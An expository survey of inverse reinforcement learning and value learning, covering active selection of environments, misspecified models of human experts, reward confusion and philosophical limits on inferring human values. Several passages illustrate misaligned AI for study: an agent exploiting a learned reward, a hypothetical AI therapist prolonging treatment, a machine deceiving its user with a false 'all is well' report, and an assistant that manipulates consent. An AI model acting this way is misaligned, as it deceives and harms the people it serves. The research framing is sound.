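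In practice, an agent rarely gets to choose its tasks, so Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that arrive in any order, even the least helpful one. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person gives a demonstration only if that policy loses more than ε. The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible weights for the lasting reward and plans with the weights at its centre. Each such mistake rules out half of the ellipsoid, and the agent fits a smaller one around the remaining half. With d unknown weights, the agent makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) mistakes.

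The agent can meet this guarantee without identifying the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the reward stays ambiguous, but the agent can repeat what it saw the first time. However, the person has to check every proposed policy and notice when it is bad.

### Choosing environments by how much they reveal

These results leave open which environments to use when demonstrations are noisy and hard to obtain. Victor Villin and colleagues address this question in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The learner has a list of environments with the same states, actions and reward but different dynamics. In each round it picks one and receives one or more trajectories from an entropy-regularised expert. It aims to infer a reward that works well in every environment on the list, so the paper measures success by the apprentice's loss in the environment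 where it does worst. Choosing environments this way makes sense when changing the environment is easier than getting more of the expert's time, as in a robotics laboratory that can easily change the mass or friction of an object.

The learner needs a measure of what each environment can reveal. Villin and colleagues use the curvature (second derivative) of the expert's optimal value with respect to the reward weights. High curvature means a small change in the reward would visibly change the expert's behaviour. For a single choice between two actions, the curvature with respect to one action's reward is βp(1 − p), where p is the probability that the expert takes that action. With β = 2, this is 0.5 if the actions are equally good, 0.21 if they differ by 1 point, and 0.005 if they differ by 3 points. Raising both rewards equally does not change behaviour, so the curvature in that direction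 is zero.

With many weights, the curvature depends on the direction in which we change them. It is zero for any direction that amounts to potential shaping, or that affects only states the agent cannot reach. The learner adds up the curvature from all the environments it has used so far and scores each environment P by

g(P) = max over directions v of (curvature of P along v) / (total curvature so far along v).

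The score g(P) is high if environment P would reveal something about the reward that earlier demonstrations left unclear. The apprentice's loss in P is also at most proportional to g(P), because behaviour in P is sensitive to exactly the parts of the reward that the learner still knows poorly. The environment with the highest score is therefore the most informative one to use next, but it also has the weakest guarantee.

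The curvature depends on the unknown true reward, so the learner has to substitute its current estimate, which may be misleading at first. The method therefore begins with a round-robin warm-up, in which the learner takes each environment in turn. Once the estimate is good enough, the learner switches to the environment with the highest score.

If the warm-up takes no more than half of the n rounds, the worst-case loss is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors. The bound depends on how many independent directions of the reward the environments can reveal together, but not on the number of environments, which affects only the length of the warm-up. Each query reduces the remaining uncertainty in some direction, so a learner that always chooses the largest remaining gain soon has only small gains left. The proven bound for round-robin alone grows with the number of environments, because the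 learner keeps returning to environments from which it can learn nothing more.

For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second term, a bias that more demonstrations cannot reduce. This bias comes from directions of the reward that matter in the new environment but not in any listed one, so reducing it requires a list that includes environments where they matter. For example, if the doors are open in every building on the list, the learner cannot find out how the expert values pushing at a locked one.

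### Random environments and mazes

Villin and colleagues first tested the method on lists of 10 random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions. They varied how much the environments in a list differed, drawing on earlier work by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour. A reward learned in one environment also works in very similar ones. Transfer is harder when the environments are very different, but together they reveal more about the reward.

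When all 10 environments revealed the same information, every method did about equally well. When the environments differed by similar amounts, the active learner chose each about equally often, much like round-robin. Its advantage was largest on uneven lists, where some environments had much in common and others were unlike the rest. The table shows 100 times the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations. "Environment design" is an earlier method by Thomas Kleine Buening and colleagues that looks for environments where the current reward estimate does worst, but it has no comparable guarantee.

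| Method | Evenly different environments | Uneven list |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection, no warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows qualify the usual argument that a learned reward transfers to a new environment better than a copied policy. IRL in a single environment did worse than copying the policy. In these environments, every action in every state had its own unknown reward, so observing the expert in only one left much of the reward ambiguous. Learning a reward did better than copying only when the learner could observe the expert in several environments.

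The second test used 100 mazes on a 7-by-7 grid, each with different walls. The expert earned a reward for waiting at any of three goals. Without a warm-up, the active learner needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case loss that round-robin reached with 100. The active learner with a warm-up caught up with the one without after about 60 trajectories. Active selection was also better than round-robin on lists of 5 and 20 mazes.

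About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls cut off every goal, yet the active learner often chose these. In them the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach have the same reward, since it would head for any that were better. The learner does not know beforehand that all actions are equal, as it does in the gridworld's jail, so it learns something from watching. In a solvable maze, differences between the other cells are harder to see because the expert heads for the goals.

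The theory requires the warm-up, but skipping it gave the best results in both tests. On the uneven lists, using a third of the budget for a warm-up raised the final loss by about 15%, and using the whole budget for round-robin roughly tripled it. Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection may already begin with environments that cover new directions, which would serve the same purpose as a warm-up. They recommend a short warm-up only as a safeguard against poor early estimates.

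The bound does not fully explain the active learner's advantage either, because it is better than the bound for round-robin only if there are more environments than directions of the reward to learn. That condition probably failed in both tests, since the random environments had 100 unknown weights and the mazes had 245. The experiments are therefore better evidence for active selection than the theorem is, though they cover only small environments and a simulated expert who behaves exactly as the learner assumes.

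A learner can also choose all its environments in advance by computing the curvature at a reward of zero. This would suit an expert who is available for only one session. This method worked fairly well in the random environments but was worse than round-robin in the mazes.

### Choosing a reward when the environment is fixed

Often the learner has recordings from only one environment and must choose a policy for a new one while many rewards still fit the data. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) distinguishes three ways to do this. The first, used by many IRL methods, is to pick any reward that fits, which works only if that reward happens to be close to the true one. The second is to minimise the largest possible regret over all the rewards that fit. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in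 Reward Learning*, also by Lazzati and Metelli, looks for rewards that are robust in this sense. The result can be overly conservative and hard to compute, and it depends on an assumed limit on the size of the rewards, without which the largest regret would be infinite.

The third way is Ramachandran and Amir's rule of planning with the average reward, here called the centroid of the rewards that fit. The average depends on how much weight each reward gets. Giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 looks neutral, but Lazzati and Metelli show that it can make some expert policies more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They construct priors that treat all policies equally, and the centroid then has a simple formula. For an optimal expert, it is 1 for the action the expert took in a state and 0 for the other actions there. For a Boltzmann-rational expert who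 can reach every state, it is

log(π(a | s) / max_b π(b | s)),

where π(a | s) is the expert's probability of taking action a. The learner can estimate this directly from recordings, without MCMC or a model of the dynamics. In the original environment, a policy that is optimal for the centroid is also optimal for the true reward.

The formula equals the Q-value of action a minus that of the best action, all multiplied by β. In the two rooms, dividing by β gives 0 for using the door from room A and −0.8 for staying there. This is the original reward after potential shaping, with each state's optimal value as its potential. An apprentice that plans with this shaped reward repeats the expert's usual actions wherever it can. Lazzati and Metelli saw this in simulations on a 10-by-10 grid. When they reversed the effect of the movement actions, the apprentice still tried to repeat the expert's actions.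 In the building with the locked door, the same apprentice would push at the door forever, although the expert would usually stay put.

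## What happens when the expert does not behave as the model assumes?

The PAC certificate holds only if the expert's choices follow the learner's model. The mildest violation of this assumption is a wrong β. Doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, so a learner that assumes a β of 4 when the expert's is 2 infers rewards half their true size. The ranking of policies stays the same, so the apprentice still chooses well. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) therefore counts the Boltzmann model as fully robust to a wrong β.

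The certificate is less robust because its tolerance is in points. This learner, which assumes too high a β, calculates a regret of 0.1 when the true regret is 0.2. Assuming too low a β is safer, because the learner then overestimates the regret and only asks more questions than it needs.

The learner cannot halve every reward if it already knows some of them. In the mud example, it knows the rewards of the goal and the ordinary cells. Suppose the mud's reward m is −40 and the expert's β is 0.1, so the expert crosses the mud 14% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 0.2 infers half the true difference in value between the routes, and concludes that m is about −30. It still correctly prefers the four-step detour. But if a wall leaves only the six-step detour, crossing is better whenever m is above −35, so the apprentice wrongly crosses and loses 4.5 points.

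### How more data can make the learner more wrong

A systematic bias can do more damage. Suppose an expert can take 6 points now or wait four steps for 10 points, and the learner doesn't know the size of the delayed reward. With γ = 0.9, the delayed reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 points now, so waiting is better by 0.56. But this expert discounts hyperbolically. It divides a reward by 1 plus a multiple of the delay, here 1 + 0.25 × 4 = 2. The delayed reward then seems worth only 5 points, and with β = 2 the expert takes the 6 points 88% of the time. Skalse and Abate cite a large body of behavioural research suggesting that hyperbolic discounting describes people better than a constant γ.

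A learner that assumes a constant γ of 0.9 can explain this behaviour only if the larger reward is worth 5 points now, so its size must be 5/0.656 = 7.6 points. Suppose the learner starts with a uniform prior over sizes from 0 to 20. After seeing the expert choose the 6 points seven times out of eight, it assigns a probability of 0.8% to waiting being better. An apprentice that takes the 6 points therefore meets the PAC condition for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, although its true regret is 0.56.

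More data makes this worse. After 25 choices, 22 of them for the 6 points, the learner gives waiting a chance of about 1 in 56,000. After 100 choices in the same proportion, its 95% interval for the larger reward runs from 7.1 to 8.1, well below the true value of 10. The theorem behind the certificate covers uncertainty about the reward but not about the model of the expert.

Other biases could produce the same choices. An expert who discounts correctly but wrongly believes that the larger reward arrives only 76% of the time would take the 6 points just as often. So would an expert with a habit of taking the 6 points 88% of the time. The learner cannot tell these experts apart just by repeating this question.

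### How large can the error be?

Skalse and Abate set out to find which errors in the model an IRL learner can tolerate. They describe the learner's model as a function f that turns each reward into a policy, and the expert's real behaviour as another such function g. If the true reward is R₂, the learner observes the policy g(R₂) and infers some reward R₁ for which f(R₁) = g(R₂). The model f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

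1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε, so the learner would also succeed if its model were correct.
3. The model f can produce every policy that g can, so the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.
4. The functions f and g are different.

Here ε is a distance between rewards instead of a regret. The ordinary distance between two lists of numbers would be misleading, because multiplying a reward by 1,000 moves it far away without changing how it ranks policies. A tiny reward and its negative are close together, even though they rank all policies in opposite orders.

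A STARC metric avoids both problems by standardising the rewards before comparing them. To standardise a reward R, it takes the reward with the smallest length among all those that differ from R only by potential shaping and redistribution over next states, then rescales it to length 1. The distance between two rewards is half the ordinary distance between their standardised versions. It is 0 if they rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. For example, in a problem with one state and three actions, the distance between the rewards (3, 2, 0) and (2, 3, 0) is 0.33, since they have the same worst action but different best actions.

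A year earlier, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) proved that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The choice of metric rests on this result. The earlier paper could only classify an inferred reward as equivalent to the true one or not, whereas the metric also measures how wrong it is.

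Skalse and Abate use this metric to show that a Boltzmann learner is robust to an expert exactly when the expert acts as a Boltzmann-rational expert would for some reward within ε of the expert's true reward. A learner that assumes a perfect expert is not robust to any misspecification when ε is small, because even a correct model would leave the ranking of policies uncertain. The only exception is problems with one state and two actions.

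That condition is hard to check in practice, so the analysis also covers particular kinds of error. One theorem concerns an expert whose policy is always close to the one the model predicts. The learner is safe only if rewards that are far apart always lead to clearly different policies. If the learner considers every reward of some fixed length, no model in which the policy changes continuously with the reward meets this requirement for any ε below 1, however close the expert's policy is to the predicted one.

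Two nearly indifferent experts show why. With β = 2, an expert who prefers action 1 by 0.001 points takes it 50.05% of the time, and one who prefers action 2 by 0.001 points takes action 1 49.95% of the time. Their rewards are a distance of 1 apart under a STARC metric, which ignores the size of rewards, even though the experts behave almost identically. An apprentice that confuses the two rewards loses only 0.001 points, but the metric treats this mistake like one that loses 1,000 points. The theorem is therefore a problem for someone who wants to know the expert's preferences, but much less of a problem for someone who wants an apprentice with low regret.

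Errors in the assumed discount rate or dynamics are more serious. If the learner's discount rate differs at all from the expert's, the learner is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. This holds in every environment where, in at least one state, the choice of action affects the next state. The same limit applies if the assumed dynamics differ at all from those the expert plans with. Both results cover perfect, Boltzmann-rational and entropy-regularised experts. Skalse and Abate describe rewards at a distance of 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, though the angle between their standardised versions is 60 degrees, and a right angle would correspond to a distance of 0.71.

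This is again because potential shaping cancels only at one discount rate. In the example with two rooms, suppose the expert's rate is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.89. The learner cannot tell whether its inferred reward should include the term 0.89Φ(s') − Φ(s). At the expert's rate, this term leaves −0.01Φ(s') at every step. If Φ is 0 in room A and 1,000 in room B, every step that ends in room B carries a penalty of 10 points, which becomes a bonus of 10 if Φ is −1,000 there instead. As the potentials grow, the two versions of the reward approach opposite rankings and the distance between them approaches 1, so the true reward must be about 0.5 or more from at least one of them. Wrong dynamics have a similar effect through redistribution.

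Skalse and Abate conclude that even very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They also note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so a learner is unlikely to have the right rate.

These are worst cases, as they acknowledge, and a prior can again exclude most of them, as long as it does not also exclude the true reward. An apprentice also avoids this problem if it plans in the same environment with the same wrong discount rate, because the errors in inference and planning cancel. It then takes the expert's most frequent action, which is still a mistake if the expert is biased.

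### Do better models of people help?

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated biased experts by changing one part of the calculation that a perfect planner would do.

| Bias | How the expert plans |
|---|---|
| Illusion of control | Treats likely outcomes as more certain than they are |
| Optimism or pessimism | Overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones |
| Prospect bias | Can weigh losses more heavily than gains, and is less sensitive to differences between large amounts |
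| Extremal | Judges a plan partly or wholly by its best moment instead of its total reward |
| Myopia | Uses too low a discount rate, or ignores everything beyond a few steps |
| Hyperbolic discounting | Discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently |

In random MDPs with 10 states, where the posterior over 64 possible rewards was computed exactly, a learner that treated biased experts as Boltzmann-rational did worse than it would have by ignoring the demonstrations and keeping its prior. Knowing the type of bias was often enough, even if the learner was wrong about its strength. A learner that modelled the wrong kind of myopia also did better than one that assumed no myopia.

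In experiments with simulated experts, bias often helped the learner, provided the learner had the correct model of the expert. With 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except prospect bias had some strength at which the expert revealed more about its reward than a perfect expert would. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, a driver that planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all of them, which gave the learner almost no information. A driver that planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if it cared enough about speed. This behaviour gave the learner 1 of the 2 bits it needed.

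Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, looked for a guarantee that better models of the expert lead to better inferred rewards. They first showed that when actions are continuous, there is always a possible expert who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but leads the learner to a badly wrong reward. The expert they constructed differs from the model only in the probabilities of the exact actions in the data, a種 of mismatch they consider unlikely in practice.

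Their positive result requires the log-probability of every action to be strongly concave in the reward's parameters, under both the learner's model and the expert's real policy. Roughly, if raising a reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. On average over datasets, the squared error in the parameters is then at most

(2/c) × (KL divergence between the expert's policy and the model's),

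where c measures how strongly concave the log-probabilities are, and the divergence is averaged over the states that the expert visits. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the limit on the squared error in the reward.

The factor 2/c can be large. For one choice between two actions with β = 2, it is about 5 if the actions differ by at most 1 point, but about 200 if they can differ by up to 3. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount rate can cause. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.9 and 0.89, their bound is 9 nats. This is too loose to be reassuring, because a model with that much error could give a probability of 1 in 8,000 to an action that the expert always takes.

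Their experiments are more encouraging. In gridworlds and a lunar lander simulation, the error in the inferred reward grew gradually as simulated experts became more short-sighted or more mistaken about the dynamics. They also recorded ten people playing the lander game and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. As the learner's model moved from a near-optimal player towards this human policy, the error fell steadily. However, the learner had to infer only one unknown number in each test, such as the position of the landing pad, so these tests involved little of the ambiguity behind Skalse and Abate's theorems.

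The two sets of results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best, which rules out the shaped rewards in the two-room example. They also average over datasets, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward. Predicting an expert's behaviour is easier than inferring the reward behind it. A better model of people improves the predictions, but it improves the inferred reward only to the extent that the prior, or a variety of environments, rules out other rewards that explain the same behaviour.

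*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also has a hopeful result for a biased expert. If the expert acts in every environment as though it had the same reward, close to its true reward, the apprentice's loss has two parts. One shrinks with more demonstrations, as before, and the other is proportional to the expert's own loss and never disappears. This assumption about the expert resembles the condition under which a Boltzmann learner is ε-robust.

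However, the theorem defines "close" very strictly. With the settings of the paper's experiments, the difference between the two rewards can have a length of at most about 0.000005, while the true reward can have a length of up to 1. A wrong β counts as such a difference, so the proof covers only tiny errors in β, though the method may tolerate larger ones.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several demonstrators and requires only a declared limit on how far each one's return falls below the best possible, not a model of their mistakes. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, so adding a demonstrator can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

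For the hyperbolic expert, which loses 0.49 points on average, the result depends heavily on the declared limit. If the limit is 0.5, the larger reward can be anywhere from 2.8 to just over 10 points, a range that includes the true value. Lowering the limit to 0.1 narrows the range to between 7.9 and 9.3 points, which excludes the true value.

Kim and colleagues prove that, if the limits are correct, the learner can approach the set of rewards it would infer from a perfect demonstrator. This holds even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, as long as every seriously wrong reward conflicts with the behaviour of at least one of them. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL and a method based on ranking the demonstrators keep a fixed error while their own method's error becomes arbitrarily small. Their learner still needs a rule for choosing a reward from the set.

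### Confusing means with ends

People often choose things for the sake of something else. Someone who orders vegetables may love the taste, or may dislike it and want to be healthy. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies what happens when a learner gives the means (an instrumental goal) some of the reward that belongs to the end (a terminal goal).

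The example has three states. In the common state, which gives no reward, an agent that tries to move on rarely succeeds, say once in 100 attempts. Success takes it to the instrumental state, which gives a reward of −1 per step. There it can stay or move on to the terminal state, which gives a large reward, say 100, and sends it back to the common state. An agent that always tries to move on earns an average of 0.97 per step. Under the worst possible policy, the agent moves to the instrumental state and stays there, earning an average of −1 per step.

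Suppose the learner gets every reward right except the instrumental state's, which it sets at 5 instead of −1. Under the inferred reward, staying there earns 5 points per step, while moving on earns an average of 1.03 because the agent spends so long in the common state. The agent therefore stays forever and earns the worst possible true return. Any value above 0.99 for the instrumental state would have the same effect.

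The theorem describes the learner's error as a mixture. Apart from its scale and an added constant, the inferred reward is

(1 − κ) × (true reward) + κ × (value of the state),

where the value includes the rewards that the state leads to, and κ is the degree of confusion. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed κ above zero, however small, the optimal policy for the inferred reward is the worst possible one if the terminal reward is large enough and success in the common state is rare enough. With the numbers above, a κ of about 0.02 is sufficient.

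This confusion can arise when people compare short clips of behaviour. A common method assumes they add up the rewards within each clip, but they may also consider where the agent ends up. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the clips are single steps and the comparisons link all the states, this method learns the value function up to a constant.

IRL from demonstrations is less exposed to this problem, because Q-values already account for future rewards. A wrong discount rate brings it back. Suppose the learner knows the expert's Q-values but assumes a rate γ' that is too low. The inverse Bellman equation then gives

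Q*(s,a) − γ'E[V*(s')] = R(s,a) + (γ − γ')E[V*(s')],

where V*(s') is the optimal value of the next state. The inferred reward is the true one plus a fraction of the value of what comes next. If γ = 0.99, a steady reward of 1 point per step has a value of 100, so an error of 0.01 in the discount rate adds a whole point to the reward. This does no harm while the apprentice plans with γ' in the same environment, but it can do harm if the apprentice later uses the correct rate.

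The theorem applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever an agent cannot often repeat the rewarding event but can easily linger just before it. They cite an agent that played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. It had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that has learned to value small steps, such as resisting a compulsion for one minute. It might keep asking for such steps and never complete the treatment, because a cured patient would leave.

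### Can active queries expose a wrong model?

The learner's choice of questions affects how quickly it finds the reward and, if its model of the expert is wrong, can also affect which reward it finds. Suppose the learner asks the hyperbolic expert the same question with ten more steps of delay on both options, so the expert chooses between 6 points after 10 steps and the larger reward after 14. The options now seem worth 1.7 and 2.2 points to the expert, so it chooses the larger reward 73% of the time. With a constant discount rate, adding the same delay to both options would never change which one is better.

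| Questions asked | Size of the larger reward the learner settles on | Apprentice's choice between 6 points now and the larger reward in four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original question | 7.6 | Takes the 6 points |
| Half of each | 8.2 | Takes the 6 points |
| Only the delayed question | 11.4 | Waits |

The true size is 10, so none of these estimates is right. Each question implies a different reward, which the assumption about biased experts in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* rules out.

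A learner that follows Reward-EIG would tend to avoid the delayed question, which is the one that reveals the problem. Once its estimate is near 7.6, its model implies that another answer to the original question is nearly four times as informative about the larger reward as an answer to the delayed one. A learner that stops when it meets the PAC condition could stop after eight answers without asking the delayed question.

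The learner has to check its predictions as well as ask the delayed question, because ordinary Bayesian updating treats the conflicting answers as noise and produces a compromise estimate such as 8.2. With an estimate of 7.6, the learner expects the expert to choose the larger reward in about 7 of 20 delayed questions, but the expert will typically choose it in about 15. If the model were right, a result of 15 or more would occur only about once in 6,000 such tests. Setting aside some questions for these tests makes the learner slightly less efficient, but gives it a chance to discover that its certificate is wrong.

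The learner could also include the bias among its hypotheses. If it considered a constant discount rate with a larger reward of 7.6 and hyperbolic discounting with a larger reward of 10 equally likely, the original question would not distinguish them, because both predict the same answers. The delayed question would provide 0.12 bits per answer, so an information-gain rule would now choose it. This works only if the hypotheses include the expert's actual bias, and they cannot cover every possible bias, because behaviour alone cannot separate an unrestricted bias from the reward.

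## Can human values be recovered from behaviour?

A biased expert can mislead a learner even about a choice between two amounts of points. People who see reward inference as a route to AI alignment hope for a machine that can solve the much larger problem of working out what people value in general.

### The case for inferring rewards

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. He argues that this fails outside the laboratory because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. For example, social media companies set their algorithms to maximise clicks, and Russell thinks the algorithms learn to change users so that their clicks become more predictable. His alternative, from *Human Compatible*, is a machine whose only objective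 is to satisfy human preferences, which is initially uncertain what they are and learns about them from human behaviour.

Bayesian IRL has a counterpart for each of these three principles. The apprentice maximises the person's reward, the prior expresses the initial uncertainty, and the likelihood turns behaviour into evidence. Ramachandran and Amir showed that an apprentice that will receive no more evidence can plan with the mean reward under its posterior, so its remaining uncertainty doesn't affect what it does. Russell points out that the uncertainty does matter when more evidence may arrive, because it can then be better to wait or ask.

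*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) discusses how to build a machine that learns what to value and acts as its operators intended. A machine whose only goal is to cure cancer might kidnap people to experiment on, since nothing in the goal forbids it. Training on examples has a similar weakness. If the examples rate happy people highly and suffering people poorly, the machine may learn to build smiling puppets, because nobody included puppets in the examples.

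Soares therefore wants the machine to notice which questions its data leave open and ask about them, as an active learner does. But he warns that it might ask about wind patterns in the first week and altitude in the second, and not ask whether the smiling figures need brains until after the programmers have lost interest. A learner that chooses questions by information gain has this weakness if its prior treats every feature as equally likely to matter, because it then expects to learn as much from asking about wind as from asking about brains.

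The argument for reward inference as a route to alignment has four premises:

1. People have values that a reward function can express.
2. Their behaviour is evidence of those values.
3. The learner can model how the values lead to the behaviour.
4. The learner's remaining uncertainty keeps the machine cautious.

### Can a reward function express what people value?

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, so it must rate one of any two outcomes as better or both as equally good. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. Spizzirri (2026) concludes in *The Specification Trap* that if Berlin was right, no reward function can represent human values completely.

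Suppose someone cannot decide between a job as a teacher and a job as a musician. If the two jobs were equal in value to them, a slightly higher salary for teaching would decide it. Many people would still be torn, even though they would always choose the better-paid teaching job over the original one. Assigning a single number to the value of each of the three jobs cannot reproduce this pattern. If the person split evenly between music and each version of teaching, a Boltzmann learner would infer from those choices that the extra salary is worth nothing, which is inconsistent with the person always choosing the better-paid teaching job over the other.

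One response is to keep a separate score for each value and reject an option only if another is at least as good on every score and better on one. Spizzirri accepts that this is an improvement, but the machine still has to choose among the remaining options. It must weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person every time, and asking is impractical for a system that makes many decisions. But people face the same difficulty, and someone undecided between jobs eventually has to take one. A machine that follows this rule still avoids many serious mistakes.

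Spizzirri's objection to the Bayesian approach is harder to answer. A learner can be uncertain about which reward function a person has, but it always assumes the person has one. Its posterior probabilities over reward functions must add up to 1, so evidence against all of them only shifts probability from one to another. This happened with the hyperbolic expert, whose conflicting answers led the learner to a compromise estimate.

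Values also change, sometimes because of the machine. Spizzirri imagines an assistant that has learned to get users' explicit consent before it does anything important. Over time it builds such a rapport that users agree to things they would once have refused. The assistant still obtains consent in the original sense, but its designers never had to consider this kind of influence. Spizzirri thinks retraining on newer data would help, but would only replace one fixed picture of human values with a more recent one.

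Russell lists changes in people's preferences among the open problems. A machine should not have an incentive to give people preferences that are easier to satisfy. Soares adds that designers cannot simply forbid the machine from influencing people, because every question affects the person who answers it. Standard active IRL treats the reward as fixed, so it cannot represent a query that changes what the expert wants.

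In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role and agreed on by the people affected, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences.

These objections are most serious for ambitious value learning. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes this as defining the behaviour we would want from an AI system, even if the definition is hopelessly impractical to compute. Most IRL research has a narrower aim. A car that parks itself has to learn how its owner trades off speed against the risk of a scratch, but not how its owner ranks liberty against mercy. Spizzirri agrees that a fixed objective is often adequate for a tool that has a limited task and is monitored by humans.

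Soares similarly distinguishes between giving a machine a concrete goal, such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions, and having it do what its operators would want if they had more knowledge and more time to think. Even the concrete goal involves wider values, since the machine has to treat kidnapping as an unacceptable means. The more freedom a machine has in how it achieves a narrow goal, the more information it needs about what people value.

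### Learning the values of several people

People who share values may weigh them differently. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn a separate reward function for each value from comparisons between trajectories. They then use IRL to infer how much weight each agent gives to each value.

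Researchers used simulated agents to test a method that infers how much weight an agent gives each value from its behaviour. In a firefighting task with two values, professionalism and proximity, the inferred weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. In a second task, agents chose routes through a road network based on Shanghai's, according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The method reproduced every agent's routes, but some of the inferred weights were wrong. One agent gave no weight to sustainability, 0.33 to comfort and 0.67 to efficiency, and the method inferred 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45.

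Faster roads also save fuel, so different weights on time and fuel can lead to the same routes. This familiar ambiguity about rewards matters if the world changes. For example, if a new engine used no more fuel on slow roads than on fast ones, the inferred weights might lead to routes the agent would not choose.

The method also assumes that each agent adds up its values with fixed weights, which Berlin would deny, and it requires the designer to supply the list of values. Knowing each person's weights does not determine how a machine should act when people disagree. Russell considers this a central unsolved problem, partly because solving it requires comparing how much different people care about something.

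### What does a choice reveal?

Someone may choose one option over another out of deep commitment, on a whim, or because other people chose it. They may also have misunderstood the options or want to influence what the AI does later. Spizzirri argues that more behavioural data cannot resolve this ambiguity. That is too strong if the aim is only to find out what the person wants, because a whim is less likely to recur than a commitment, and someone who misunderstood the options may choose differently after an explanation.

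Spizzirri's argument is stronger when applied to what the machine ought to do. The philosopher David Hume observed that facts alone never imply what ought to be the case. Even perfect knowledge of a person's preferences would not show that a machine should satisfy them. Russell's first principle adds the ethical assumption that it should, but not everyone accepts this. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that AI should be aligned with human preferences at all, since some people are sociopaths and sadists. Russell also counts the preferences of evil people among the open problems.

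Choices can also mislead the learner when people lack information. Soares gives the example of someone whose friend has to go into hiding. A machine could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well and spend the saved resources making the person's life more comfortable. A person who trusts the report may seem happier in the second case, but would be horrified to learn the truth. The basic IRL model assumes that the expert knows the current state, so a learner that relies on it could conclude that the person approves of an outcome they don't know about.

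### Separating values from mistakes

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner could infer if it knew exactly what a person would do in every situation but assumed nothing about how the person makes decisions. They describe the person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward and p is a "planner" that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. If the person's policy is π, the learner has to find the right pair among all those with p(R) = π.

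Their first theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. For any reward R and policy π, we can choose a planner p that ignores its input and always produces π, so p(R) = π. Observing the person in more environments helps when the planner is known, but not here, because π already specifies what the person does in every situation.

This ignorance can lead to high regret. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and consider a reward R and its negative, −R. An apprentice's regret under R is the best possible return minus its own return. Its regret under −R is its own return minus the worst possible return, with both returns measured under R. The two regrets add up to the gap between the best and worst returns, so at least one is at least half that gap.

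If we choose the R with the largest gap, this gap is also the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Whatever the apprentice does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives it at least half of this maximum regret. Armstrong and Mindermann take this result from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues (2017) on corrupted reward signals. For example, suppose an apprentice must choose once between two actions, one worth +1 and the other −1, without knowing which is which. Its expected regret is 1 if it tosses a coin, but its regret may be 2 if it always picks the same action.

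Preferring simple explanations does not rule out useless pairs, because some of them are among the simplest. A standard way to formalise this preference is to measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and to halve the pair's prior probability for every extra bit. The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's three examples of simple but useless pairs to an expert who walks around the mud.

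| Planner | Reward | Implied explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always produces π | 0 for everything | The expert wants nothing and walks around the mud out of habit |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The expert wants to take exactly the steps it takes |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the action in π, 0 for any other | The expert hates every step it takes and always does what it hates most |

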